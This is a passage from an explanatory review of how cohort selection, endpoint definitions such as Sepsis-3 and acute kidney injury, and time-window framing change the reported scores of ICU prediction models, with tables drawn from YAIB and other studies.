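A similar problem affects predictions of death after discharge. *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025), a study of clinical notes, reports that including patients who died in the hospital artificially improved its scores for post-discharge mortality, because those patients' outcomes are very easy to predict. It was unclear whether earlier papers had excluded such patients, so the study presents its comparison with those papers' scores as only indicative.

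### The same rules in four databases

YAIB can apply the same task definition to several databases, which shows how much the data source matters. The table gives the GRU's results on the mortality task when trained and tested within each database. The percentages come from the published counts.

| Database | Stays kept after the 30-hour minimum | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
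| AmsterdamUMCdb | 10,535 (47%) | 15.8% | 0.839 | 0.538 |
| HiRID | 12,859 (40%) | 8.5% | 0.848 | 0.394 |
| eICU | 113,382 (62%) | 5.5% | 0.860 | 0.356 |
| MIMIC-IV | 52,045 (69%) | 7.3% | 0.876 | 0.428 |

Amsterdam has the lowest AUROC and the highest AUPRC for five of the six models. For the sixth, gradient boosting, its AUROC is within 0.001 of the lowest. Death therefore looks hardest to predict in Amsterdam by AUROC but easiest by AUPRC. Van de Water and colleagues attribute the high AUPRC to prevalence, which is nearly three times as high in Amsterdam as in eICU.

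The GRU's AUROC varied by 0.037 across the four databases. Within any one database, the six models that van de Water and colleagues tested differed by at most 0.016, so the database mattered more than the choice of model.

The same rules also select different kinds of patients in different databases. The median ICU stay is 24 hours in the Amsterdam and Bern data, 42 hours in eICU and 48 hours in MIMIC-IV. A 30-hour minimum removes more than half of the stays in Amsterdam and Bern but less than a third in MIMIC-IV. The share of surgical admissions also differs, from 72% in Amsterdam to 34% in MIMIC-IV and 19% in eICU.

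### Training on one database and testing on another

Van de Water and colleagues also tested each GRU on the other three databases. For each test database, they trained one more model on the other three combined. Each cell again shows AUROC, then AUPRC.

| Trained on | Tested on AmsterdamUMCdb | Tested on HiRID | Tested on eICU | Tested on MIMIC-IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.839 / 0.538 | 0.796 / 0.278 | 0.778 / 0.289 | 0.804 / 0.334 |
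| HiRID | 0.805 / 0.461 | 0.848 / 0.394 | 0.773 / 0.243 | 0.805 / 0.323 |
| eICU | 0.821 / 0.492 | 0.794 / 0.301 | 0.860 / 0.356 | 0.860 / 0.399 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.816 / 0.509 | 0.785 / 0.286 | 0.817 / 0.280 | 0.876 / 0.428 |
| The other three | 0.825 / 0.499 | 0.796 / 0.314 | 0.824 / 0.306 | 0.839 / 0.379 |

The models within each column are tested on the same patients, so comparing them is fair. The locally trained model always had the highest AUROC, 0.014 to 0.052 above the best model trained elsewhere. A model trained on three databases combined did at least as well as the best model from a single outside database, except on MIMIC-IV, where the eICU model was better by 0.021.

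Each row shows one trained model's scores in different places, so the changes can come from the patients, the way hospitals record their data, or a poor fit between the model and its new setting. The HiRID model's AUROC falls by 0.043 when it is tested on the Amsterdam data, but its AUPRC rises from 0.394 to 0.461. The eICU model's AUROC is the same on MIMIC-IV as on eICU, but 0.066 lower on HiRID.

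Calibration can help separate these causes. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* tested a model trained on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. Its inputs included summaries of how each measurement changed over 48 hours. The AUROC was 0.870 on later patients from the same hospital and 0.819 on eICU, although death rates were similar (13.7% and 12.3%). But the predicted risks matched the outcomes better in eICU. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, was 1.15 in eICU and 1.28 in Boston, and the average predicted risk was also closer to the actual death rate in eICU. Van Amsterdam expects this pattern when the case mix changes.

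By contrast, the AUROC of Uddin and colleagues' network fell from about 0.89 in MIMIC-IV to 0.809 in eICU. Its calibration slope fell from at least 0.90 to 0.72, which means its predictions were too extreme for the new patients. At least part of the problem here seems to be that the model transfers poorly. Less complete records may also have contributed, since only 36% of eICU stays had a lactate measurement, compared with 68% in MIMIC-IV.

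Even within eICU, AUROC varies by hospital. Uddin and colleagues averaged the predictions of five training runs and calculated the AUROC for each hospital. Among the 115 hospitals with at least 100 stays and 10 deaths, the middle half of the AUROCs ranged from 0.776 to 0.858. Some of that spread is due to chance, because many of the hospitals had few deaths.

### The period of the test data

Public databases hide the real dates of care, so for years most researchers split their data at random. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, 2019) obtained the true years for MIMIC-III and tested models on each year's data after training them on data from all earlier years. The models predicted death in the ICU from the first 24 hours of data in 21,877 stays.

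In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and the codes for every measurement changed. Heart rate, for instance, went from code 211 to code 220045. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost as much as 0.29 AUROC relative to its first test year when it used the raw codes. After experts grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, the largest loss was 0.06. Most of the loss therefore came from the change in how the hospital stored its data, not from changes in the patients. With the raw codes, a random split overstated performance on future years, giving an AUROC of 0.82 when the average over those years was 0.76. With the grouped codes, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

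More recent results on MIMIC-IV show that scores can also be higher in a later test period. The network of Uddin and colleagues scored 0.878 on held-out stays from its training period, 2008–2016, but 0.900 on 2017–2019 and 0.896 on 2020–2022. The score for the last period, which overlaps the COVID-19 pandemic, was higher despite longer stays and a higher death rate. Logistic regression, gradient boosting and another neural network also improved by roughly 0.02. Because all four models improved, the likely explanation is the test set. The later patients may have been easier to rank or their records more complete, or the earlier test set, with about 400 deaths, may have been hard by chance.

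### When a narrower cohort is the right one

A cohort can be too broad as well as too narrow. Uddin and colleagues state that their model is intended only for patients still in the ICU 48 hours after admission. A doctor who wants a prediction at hour 48 has no use for a performance score that partly reflects patients who died or went home the day before. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide, warns that a badly defined cohort gives performance estimates that don't reflect clinical practice.

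A hospital can use a cohort rule only if staff can apply it at the prediction time. Staff at hour 48 can see which patients are still in the ICU, but at hour 24 they can't know for certain who will still be there at hour 30, so a hospital could not limit a model to YAIB's mortality cohort. Nor could it apply the rule used by Nestor and colleagues, who predicted at hour 24 and required a stay of 36 hours to prevent leakage. These rules remove trivial predictions from a benchmark, but a hospital using the model would also have to score the patients who are about to leave or die. The model's AUROC might then be closer to the higher figure from the 24-hour cohort, though the extra accuracy would be of little use.

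Even when staff can apply the inclusion rule, the score covers only patients who meet it. Uddin and colleagues did not test their model on patients who had moved to an ordinary ward by hour 48, so a hospital that wanted to use it to monitor ward patients would need a separate evaluation.

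## The endpoint: what counts as the event

Death is the clearest endpoint in hospital records, but a study still has to specify where and by when a death must occur to count. Verboom, Frencken and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients*, followed patients with suspected infections in two Dutch ICUs. Of the 976 who had sepsis around the time they arrived, 197 (20%) died in the ICU, 277 (28%) died before leaving the hospital, and 328 (34%) died within 90 days. If the task is to predict death in the ICU, the 80 patients who died later in the hospital are labeled as survivors, and many of them would probably be hard to distinguish from those who died in the ICU.

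The databases also restrict the choice of endpoint. Some have no data on hospital mortality, so van de Water and colleagues used death in the ICU throughout YAIB. MIMIC-IV flags only whether a patient died during the hospital stay, so they counted a death as an ICU death if the patient's last ward was the ICU. They set the time of death to the last heart rate or blood pressure reading in HiRID and to ICU discharge in AmsterdamUMCdb. An error of a few hours in the time of death doesn't matter if the endpoint is death before discharge, but it changes which hours count as positive in an hourly task.

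Sepsis and acute kidney injury are harder to define, because hospital records don't reliably record when either begins. Researchers have to define the event using other entries, such as laboratory results and drug orders, and small differences in the definition can change which patients are counted as having the event and when.

### How Sepsis-3 turns a record into a label

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. *Application of the Sepsis-3 criteria to describe sepsis epidemiology* explains that doctors have no accepted, objective test for it. In 2016 an international task force published the current consensus criteria, Sepsis-3, which require both a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction.

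To find suspected infections, researchers usually look for a culture (a sample that the laboratory checks for microbes) and antibiotics close together. If the antibiotics came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours. The time of suspicion is the time of the earlier event.

The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) measures organ dysfunction by giving 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system. The liver, for example, gets 1 point when bilirubin, a waste product in the blood, exceeds 1.2 mg/dL, and 4 points above 11.9. A patient counts as having sepsis if the total rises by at least two points in a window around the time infection is suspected, often from 48 hours before it to 24 hours after.

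Suppose a man enters the ICU with a SOFA score of 1. At hour 20, falling platelets and rising creatinine bring his score to 3. A doctor orders a blood culture at hour 26 and starts antibiotics at hour 28. He meets the criteria for sepsis, but the criteria don't specify when it began. It could be hour 20, when his organ function worsened, or hour 26, when the doctor first suspected an infection. A third option is to use the earlier of the two. A model that must give six hours' warning has to predict his sepsis by hour 14 if onset is set at hour 20, or by hour 20 if onset is set at hour 26.

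The baseline from which the score must rise is also open to interpretation. Van de Water and colleagues use the lowest value in the previous 24 hours, while other studies use the first value or assume a healthy baseline of zero. Some require only a score of at least 2, whether or not it has risen. Verboom and colleagues applied four versions of the criteria to 1,081 patients who had a suspected infection at admission and 501 who developed one in the ICU.

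| Requirement for organ dysfunction | Share with sepsis, infection at admission | Share with sepsis, infection acquired in the ICU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise of 2 points within a four-day window | 90% | 52% |
| Rise of 2 points within a two-day window | 68% | 22% |
| Score of at least 2 within the four-day window | 96% | 99% |
| Score of at least 2 on the day the infection began | 89% | 96% |

Hospital mortality was nearly the same across versions for infections present at admission (27% to 28%), and ranged from 35% to 42% for ICU-acquired infections. Checking only whether the septic patients had a plausible death rate would therefore miss most of the difference in who counted as septic.

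Researchers also change the definition of the event when data are missing. HiRID has no records of cultures and eICU has few, so *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (Moor, Bennet and colleagues, 2021) defined suspected infection in those databases by repeated doses of antibiotics. It compared this substitute with the definition that uses cultures in two databases that record them. The measure was the Jaccard similarity, the number of patients who meet both definitions divided by the number who meet at least one. The similarity was 0.69 in MIMIC-III but 0.42 in AmsterdamUMCdb, where most patients had surgery and many received antibiotics to prevent infection. Among the Amsterdam patients who had not had surgery, it was 0.78.

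Studies may use the name "Sepsis-3" for any of these versions, and for definitions that differ more. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* requires at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* replaces SOFA with quick SOFA, a much simpler bedside score.

### Three onset rules on the same records

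*Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the choice of onset time affects a model's score. It uses only the MIMIC-III patients recorded in the newer of the database's two charting systems, because antibiotic records from the early years are sparse. It excludes, among others, patients who had antibiotics before entering the ICU, elective surgical patients, patients in the cardiothoracic surgical unit, and anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of entering the ICU. Depending on the onset rule and the width of the SOFA window, this left 867 to 2,178 admissions with sepsis.

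They trained gradient boosting, an LSTM, and a modified version of the Cox model, a standard method for analyzing the time until an event, to estimate every hour the risk of sepsis within the next six hours. They trained each model separately for each onset rule, using only data from before onset.

The "strict" rows in the table come from a second analysis, explained below. The rule that takes the earlier time has only one row because it already uses the strict exclusions.

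| Onset of sepsis | Patients excluded for early sepsis | Gradient boosting | LSTM | Cox model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organ dysfunction | By the same rule | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Organ dysfunction | Strict | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| Suspected infection | By the same rule | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Suspected infection | Strict | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| Earlier of the two | Strict | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

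Gradient boosting was the best model under every onset rule, and the Cox model was the worst. But gradient boosting scored 0.829 when onset was the earlier of the two times, while the Cox model scored 0.844 when onset was the time of suspicion. If two papers had each reported one of these results, a reader could easily conclude that the Cox model was better. Cohen and colleagues report that the onset rule changed AUROC by 0 to 0.06 and the choice of model changed it by 0.01 to 0.05.

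Much of the onset rule's effect came from changing which patients were in the cohort. Taking the earlier of the two times gives the earliest onsets, so it excludes the most patients for having sepsis within four hours. Suppose a patient's SOFA score rises at hour 3 and a doctor orders a culture at hour 20. This patient is excluded if onset is the earlier time, but stays in the cohort if onset is the time of suspicion, which gives the model 17 hours of visible organ dysfunction to learn from.

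Cohen and colleagues therefore retrained the models after removing these patients under all three rules. The gap between the highest and lowest scores across the rules shrank from 0.040 to 0.022 for gradient boosting, from 0.063 to 0.012 for the LSTM and from 0.064 to 0.015 for the Cox model. The misleading comparison also disappeared, because the Cox model's best score was now 0.795, well below gradient boosting's 0.829. Most of the endpoint's apparent effect on the two weaker models therefore came from which patients remained in the cohort. This distinction doesn't help readers compare published scores, though, because a study that excludes early sepsis changes its cohort whenever it changes its onset rule.

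Some changes mattered much less. Widening or narrowing the SOFA window changed the number of septic patients considerably but barely affected the models' ROC curves. Accepting cultures of samples other than blood lowered every score, by as much as 0.037 for the LSTM.

Cohen and colleagues consider the time of organ dysfunction the most clinically meaningful definition of onset for past records, and they point out that the models' higher scores for the time of suspicion don't make that the best definition. The time of suspicion is when a doctor acted, so a model that predicts it may partly be predicting the doctor's decision, which is less useful if the model is meant to alert doctors before they suspect an infection.

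### Three definitions of sepsis in YAIB

Van de Water and colleagues varied the definition itself. They trained gradient boosting and a GRU on MIMIC-IV to predict the onset of sepsis every hour, using three definitions:

- YAIB's own version of Sepsis-3 requires at least three days of continuous antibiotics, or antibiotics until death if the patient dies sooner.
- The version used by Moor and colleagues also follows Sepsis-3 but has no three-day requirement.
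- A version published by Calvert and colleagues in 2016 adapts the older Sepsis-2 criteria, which rely more on signs of inflammation, such as fever, a fast heart rate, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count.

| Definition | Stays | Stays with sepsis | Gradient boosting, AUROC / AUPRC | GRU, AUROC / AUPRC | GRU's lead in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YAIB | 67,056 | 5.6% | 0.759 / 0.043 | 0.792 / 0.061 | 0.033 |
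| Moor and colleagues | 53,642 | 16.6% | 0.724 / 0.105 | 0.809 / 0.177 | 0.085 |
| Calvert and colleagues | 65,901 | 3.7% | 0.622 / 0.018 | 0.892 / 0.093 | 0.270 |

The GRU outperforms gradient boosting under every definition, but its lead is modest under YAIB's and very large under Calvert's. A paper that used only one of these definitions would therefore report a very different advantage for the neural network than a paper that used the other. The hardest definition to predict also differs between the models. Calvert's gives the GRU its highest AUROC and gradient boosting its lowest.

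Van de Water and colleagues don't test why. One possibility is that the GRU, which reads the measurements in order, can track the four signs of inflammation, all among YAIB's inputs, as they develop toward the label's thresholds, while gradient boosting gets only current values and summaries of the past. In the main YAIB results, the GRU has an AUROC of 0.836 on MIMIC-IV under YAIB's own definition, 0.044 higher than in this experiment, so small differences in the table deserve less weight.

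Both models have a much lower AUPRC under YAIB's definition than under Moor and colleagues' definition, which van de Water and colleagues attribute to the lower prevalence. The share of stays with sepsis and the GRU's AUPRC are both about a third as high under YAIB's definition. When precision is this low, it is roughly proportional to prevalence, so prevalence alone could explain the fall. Gradient boosting has a higher AUROC under YAIB's definition, despite its lower AUPRC. However, the cohorts also differ by more than 13,000 stays, so the antibiotic rule is not the only change.

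A better label may justify a lower AUPRC. Doctors often start antibiotics as a precaution and stop them when an infection seems unlikely. When Verboom and colleagues had each case reviewed afterwards, 10% of the suspected infections at admission and 33% of those acquired in the ICU turned out not to be infections. Requiring three days of antibiotics probably removes many of these cases. Van de Water and colleagues chose this rule because they thought it would make the predictions more useful to doctors.

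Models trained on different definitions of sepsis can also have almost the same AUROC even when the definitions select different patients. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (Chaganti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) labeled 96,992 emergency patients in MIMIC-IV using Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, a definition developed for surveillance. The Adult Sepsis Event requires at least four days of antibiotics and stronger evidence of organ dysfunction. Only 52% of the patients who met Sepsis-3 also met the Adult Sepsis Event definition. The rest more often had chronic kidney or liver disease or clotting disorders, which can raise the SOFA score without an infection. The models trained on the two labels had AUROCs of 0.881 and 0.883.

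Chaganti and colleagues then combined the models and reached an AUROC of 0.900, which they call a significant improvement. But they scored the combined model against a label that also combined the two definitions. The gain may therefore come from a clearer set of cases, and the score doesn't show that the combined model would do better on either original label. For each definition, the study also left out more than 11,000 patients who didn't meet the criteria but had a billing code for sepsis or a positive culture. Such borderline patients are likely to be hard to classify, so leaving them out probably raised all of these AUROCs.

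### When the inputs define the label

When an endpoint is constructed from measurements, those measurements are often also inputs to the model. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) call them *defining features* in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*. A model that has them can score well by reconstructing the endpoint's definition, without learning anything new about the disease.

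They demonstrated this with records from 620 patients in a surgical ICU in Mannheim, Germany. They used a generalized additive model, which fits a separate curve for each input and adds the curves together, so a researcher can see what each input contributes. They first predicted the liver part of the SOFA score, which depends only on bilirubin. With bilirubin among the inputs, the model explained 100% of the variation in the label, and the bilirubin curve had steps at the same thresholds as the official scoring table. The other inputs contributed almost nothing. Without bilirubin, the model used all the other inputs but explained only 26% of the variation.

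| Label | Defining features | Variation explained with them | Variation explained without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liver SOFA score | Bilirubin | 100% | 26% |
| Kidney SOFA score | Creatinine and urine output | 95% | 25% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 98% | 6% |

The sepsis result is surprising, since Sepsis-3 also requires organ dysfunction. But Hagmann and colleagues required only a SOFA score of at least 2, and 98% of the observations with a suspected infection met that requirement, so knowing whether doctors suspected an infection was almost enough to know the label. Verboom and colleagues found something similar at admission, where 90% of patients with a suspected infection met the full Sepsis-3 criteria.

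A model that relies on the features that define its endpoint can fail when they are missing. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network on 43 inputs to predict the liver score, and it reached 97% accuracy. When they replaced bilirubin with its average value during testing, the network predicted a score of zero in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76%, about the same as always guessing zero. A network trained without bilirubin also reached only 76%, so the other inputs may have contained little information about the score.

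Using the same measurement in both the input and the label makes it unclear what a high score means. This is not quite the same as label leakage, because a doctor may legitimately use creatinine to diagnose kidney failure, and the value is available at the time.

In the experiments, models predicted the label for the same moment as the measurements, which is easier than forecasting. Hagmann and colleagues expect the problem to extend to forecasts, because a patient's next creatinine value tends to resemble the last one, especially if researchers fill gaps by carrying old values forward. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The effect should be weaker when the label requires a new rise in SOFA several hours later, since current values alone can't determine whether that will happen.

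Researchers can exclude some of the features that define the event from a model's inputs. Moor and colleagues excluded antibiotics, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, so that their model wouldn't merely detect that doctors were already treating sepsis. They kept laboratory values and vital signs, several of which are used to calculate the SOFA score. Chaganti and colleagues found that creatinine and platelets, which are also used in the score, were among the three most important inputs to their Sepsis-3 model. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a 2026 review, reports that several other studies use severity scores such as SOFA as labels, inclusion criteria or inputs.

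Hagmann and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to keep the labeling separate from the inputs, for example by having experts decide who has sepsis. The other is to forecast the measurements themselves and then apply the definition to the forecasts, which makes the definition's role explicit.

### Acute kidney injury and the missing baseline

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Most researchers define it by the criteria of KDIGO, an international guideline group. A patient qualifies if blood creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to at least 1.5 times its baseline within seven days, or if urine output stays too low. The baseline is often unknown because many patients had no blood test before they became ill, so the definition is less precise than it looks next to Sepsis-3. Kamel Rahimi, Ghadimi and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning clinical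 prediction models for acute kidney injury*, counted 18 ways of estimating the baseline in 27 studies.

They compared three of these baseline methods on MIMIC-IV, using data from the first day in the ICU to predict kidney injury on the second or third. The first method took the lowest creatinine value on the first day as the baseline. The second used the same value, but only after excluding patients who already had kidney injury according to an estimate based on age and sex. The third used the average creatinine from the months before admission, or the age and sex estimate when no earlier test existed. Kidney injury occurred in 21.0%, 18.3% and 16.7% of patients in the respective cohorts. Gradient boosting had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.50 with the first method and 0.43 with the other two.

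Like AUPRC, F1 depends on prevalence. A rule that flagged every patient would score about 0.35, 0.31 and 0.29 in the three cohorts, so much of the drop from 0.50 to 0.43 may be due to prevalence. After studying the model's false alarms, Kamel Rahimi and colleagues changed the baseline again, to the average of all creatinine values from the 180 days before ICU admission, including the final week. The F1 score rose to 0.58. This rise is harder to attribute to prevalence, because the share of patients with kidney injury was almost unchanged at 17.3%. The new labels may well be more accurate, but a reader who saw only the two scores might credit the improvement to a better model.

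The circularity problem appears here too. The lowest creatinine value on the first day was one of the model's most important inputs, and two of the three methods also used it as the baseline for the label.

Studies also differ on whether to count urine output. *A simple real-time model for predicting acute kidney injury in hospitalized patients* leaves it out because ordinary wards seldom record it. Van de Water and colleagues include it and assume a weight of 75 kg when a patient's weight is missing, since the threshold depends on weight. *A deep-learning model to continuously predict severe acute kidney injury* notes that counting urine output finds more cases and can find them earlier. The severity and time window of the predicted injury also vary. Of the three models in *Systematic review of externally validated machine learning models*, one predicts any kidney injury within seven days,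 another predicts any within 48 hours, and the third predicts only moderate or severe injury within 48 hours.

### One standard definition or several

The main argument for a standard definition is that it would make results comparable. According to *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria*, reported incidence and mortality could vary three- to tenfold under the sepsis criteria of the 1990s. The Sepsis-3 task force wanted to make reporting more consistent. Cohen and colleagues want doctors and machine-learning researchers to go further and agree on a gold standard that anyone can extract from electronic records.

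Sepsis-3 especially supports the second half of that proposal. Researchers already had a consensus definition, but they coded it in different ways and so identified different patients. A standard would therefore need to include the code, the onset time and rules for missing data, though it still couldn't recover cultures missing from a database.

Standards also change. In October 2025 an updated score, SOFA-2, replaced some of the original thresholds to reflect modern intensive care. Changes include adjusting urine output for body weight and allowing a fingertip oxygen reading in place of a blood test. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions to 74,615 patients with suspected infections in three databases. The two versions gave the same sepsis classification for 89.6% of the patients. Another 3.5% had sepsis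 only under the original score, and 6.8% only under SOFA-2.

Even when both versions identified sepsis, the hour of onset matched in only 61% of cases. SOFA-2 gave an earlier time in 23% and a later time in 16%. A paper that uses Sepsis-3 now also has to state which SOFA score it used. Zhu and colleagues recommend using both until experts update the sepsis criteria.

Several definitions are useful because a single one would suit some purposes poorly. A hospital that wants to start treatment sooner needs an onset time that comes before doctors would otherwise act. A health agency that counts cases afterwards can wait to see whether the antibiotics continued for four days. For training a model, *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction* (2025) uses diagnosis codes and has a medical expert review every suspected case, a choice that favors missing some cases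 of sepsis over training on doubtful ones.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by reporting results under a common definition as well as the one that fits their purpose. This takes little extra work once the code exists, and Dutta and colleagues have scored a deployed model under three definitions of sepsis. But to compare methods of building models, researchers should also retrain each model for each definition, as van de Water and colleagues did. Otherwise a model may score poorly only because its developers trained it to predict a different event.

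## Time windows and inputs: what the model sees, and when it predicts

Even when two studies use the same patients and endpoint, "predicts sepsis 12 hours ahead" can describe different tasks. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) lists several things such a model might predict: whether sepsis will begin within the next 12 hours, in exactly 12 hours, or between 8 and 12 hours from now. The model may also predict once per stay or every hour.

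### Five choices about time

The timing of a prediction task depends on five separate choices:

- The length of the observation window determines how far back the model's data go.
- The *gap*, or lead time, is a period right after the prediction time in which events don't count, often because a warning would come too late to help.
- The prediction horizon can be short or long, and it starts only after any gap.
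- The *frequency* is how often the model predicts during a stay.
- The *anchor* is the moment from which the researcher counts to find the prediction time, such as admission, eight o'clock each morning, or death.

Changing one of these settings often changes another. If the window starts at admission and the model makes its prediction when the window closes, lengthening the window from 24 to 48 hours also moves the prediction a day later. If there is a gap between the prediction and the period in which outcomes count, events inside the gap need a rule. With a six-hour gap, a patient who dies four hours after the prediction must be either labeled negative or excluded.

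A longer horizon can lower AUROC while raising prevalence. Shashikumar, Josef and colleagues (2019) used the records of 25,820 ICU patients at two Atlanta hospitals to develop *DeepAISE*, a model that predicts sepsis every hour. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 with a four-hour horizon to 0.88 with a 12-hour one. But with the longer horizon, up to 12 hours before each onset count as positive instead of up to four, so AUPRC could rise even as AUROC falls.

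### One stay under three framings

In the invented example, the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia entered the ICU at hour 0, moved to a ward at hour 90 and died there at hour 210. The table shows how three mortality tasks would use her record.

| Framing | Prediction times | Data the model may use | Her labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prediction, counted from admission; death before discharge | Hour 48 | Hours 0–48 | One positive |
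| A prediction every 24 hours, counted from admission; death within the next 24 hours | Hours 24, 48, 72 and so on to 192 | Everything up to each prediction | Seven negatives, then one positive |
| One prediction, 24 hours before the stay ends; death at the end of the stay | Hour 186 | Hours 174–186 | One positive |

At hour 48, the first two framings give the model the same data but opposite labels. If the database held only ICU records, the second framing would produce three examples, at hours 24, 48 and 72, all negative.

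The third framing gives her the same label as the first but uses data from shortly before her death, when she was probably much sicker. Hospital staff could use a model at the times set by the first two framings but not the third, because at hour 186 nobody knew that she had 24 hours to live.

### Counting back from the event

Staff can use a model only if they can recognize the prediction time when it arrives. They can recognize admission, a set clock time, or an action of their own, such as ordering a blood test. Discharge also works if the task is to predict, as the patient leaves, whether she will return within 30 days. But staff can't recognize "twenty-four hours before discharge" when it arrives, because they can't be sure when a patient will leave.

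Counting back from the end of the stay also makes the patients easier to rank. The model makes its prediction a day before each patient dies or goes home, when the two groups differ about as much as they ever will.

Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, measured this effect on 49,909 adult admissions in MIMIC-III, of which 5,244 ended in death. They built two versions of the mortality task with the same admissions and labels. The model predicted 12 hours after admission in the first version and 24 hours before death or discharge in the second. A linear classifier trained and tested on the second version had an AUROC of 0.963, but it did much worse when tested 12 hours after admission. Prevalence was 10.5% in both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

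Sherman and colleagues also tried a version that counted back from the end of the stay to admission in 24-hour steps, and the very high score disappeared. They suspect the single-prediction model had scored so well because they had tested it only on the easiest cases, those just before the stay ended.

Training on data counted back from the event can also make a model worse in realistic use. When they tested mortality models that updated their predictions throughout the stay, training on examples counted from admission gave an AUROC of 0.882, while training on examples counted back from the end gave 0.831. (The 0.963 comes from the single-prediction task, so the difference between 0.963 and 0.831 isn't a measure of the anchor's effect alone.)

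Their second task, predicting low blood potassium, shows the same pattern. A model trained to predict 12 hours before each potassium test had an AUROC of 0.897 when tested the same way, but 0.740 when it had to predict every 12 hours from admission. A model trained on the 12-hourly predictions scored 0.829. These results deserve less weight than the mortality results for two reasons. First, if a patient had no potassium result at the target time, the researchers used the latest earlier one as the label, and that result may already have been among the inputs. Second, when a model predicted each result at the moment a doctor ordered the test, its AUROC was 0.738. Sherman and colleagues suggest that doctors order tests when they expect a change, which would make the results harder to predict. But that doesn't explain why predictions made 12 hours earlier, for nearly the same set of tests, scored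 0.897.

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) call the general problem *temporal bias* in their paper *Temporal bias in case-control design*. A case-control study compares people who had an event with people who did not, often using data from a fixed time before the event. They illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme example, predicting childbirth from insurance claims. Their case-control models used one month of records from three months before delivery, when every woman in the case group was already pregnant. A more realistic task used each woman's January records to predict whether she would give birth that year. Women who would deliver in November were not yet pregnant in January, so their records contained little useful information.

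The case-control models scored highest when tested on case-control data, but they did far worse on the January task. Models trained for the January task had intermediate scores, which reflected how much could be predicted from the January records. Few diseases begin as abruptly as pregnancy, so the effect will usually be smaller.

### Four framings of the same sepsis data

Lauritsen and colleagues tested the effect of framing on 19,976 admissions to general wards in Denmark, 6.25% of which involved sepsis. They trained five algorithms, including XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, under four framings, always with a 12-hour observation window. In the first framing, the model made its prediction exactly 12 hours before onset, and patients without sepsis received a random "onset" time. In the other three, the model predicted whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours.

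| When the model predicts | Negatives per positive | Best AUROC | Best AUPRC | AUROC of XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours before onset | 15 | 0.906 | 0.466 | 0.777 |
| Every six hours | 750 | 0.756 | 0.007 | 0.756 |
| Every six hours once the SOFA score exceeds 0 | 483 | 0.747 | 0.011 | 0.747 |
| Whenever staff assess the patient's early warning score | 244 | 0.779 | 0.192 | 0.779 |

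The framing that no hospital could use has the best scores on both metrics. Its model also associated high blood oxygen with sepsis, which is medically wrong. Lauritsen and colleagues think this may come from bias in the framing. However, the gain in AUROC depended heavily on the algorithm. XGBoost scored about the same under all four framings, and the 0.906 came from a variant of the random forest. Counting back from the event doesn't raise every model's score by a predictable amount, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a set number.

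The last row of the table shows that even a realistic trigger for predictions can affect the score. Positives were about three times as common as in the six-hourly task, but AUPRC was about 27 times as high, so prevalence alone probably doesn't explain the increase. The records were also more complete. Heart rate was missing from 37% of the six-hourly examples but from none of those recorded when staff assessed the patient. Staff may also assess patients more often when worried about them.

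Lauritsen and colleagues also classified 19 earlier sepsis studies by their framing. All 19 aligned at least some of their data to the end of the record, either sepsis onset or the end of the admission, and only two also aligned data to an earlier point such as admission. Some made predictions throughout the stay, not only in the hours just before onset. But readers can't assume that a published sepsis score comes from a task that staff could carry out.

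### When a longer window helps and when it seems to hurt

Published results disagree about whether more data improves or worsens a prediction. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to recreate the cohorts of published mortality studies, including a 2015 study by Caballero Barajas and Akella that reported results for the first 24, 48 and 72 hours of data.

| Observation window | AUROC in the original study | Reproduction, gradient boosting | Reproduction, logistic regression |
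| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | 0.866 | 0.906 | 0.886 |
| 48 hours | 0.799 | 0.923 | 0.903 |
| 72 hours | 0.739 | 0.931 | 0.914 |

The original AUROC falls by 0.127 as the window grows, while the reproduction's gradient boosting score rises by 0.025. Because the effect of a longer window varies, readers can't apply a fixed correction for window length when comparing papers.

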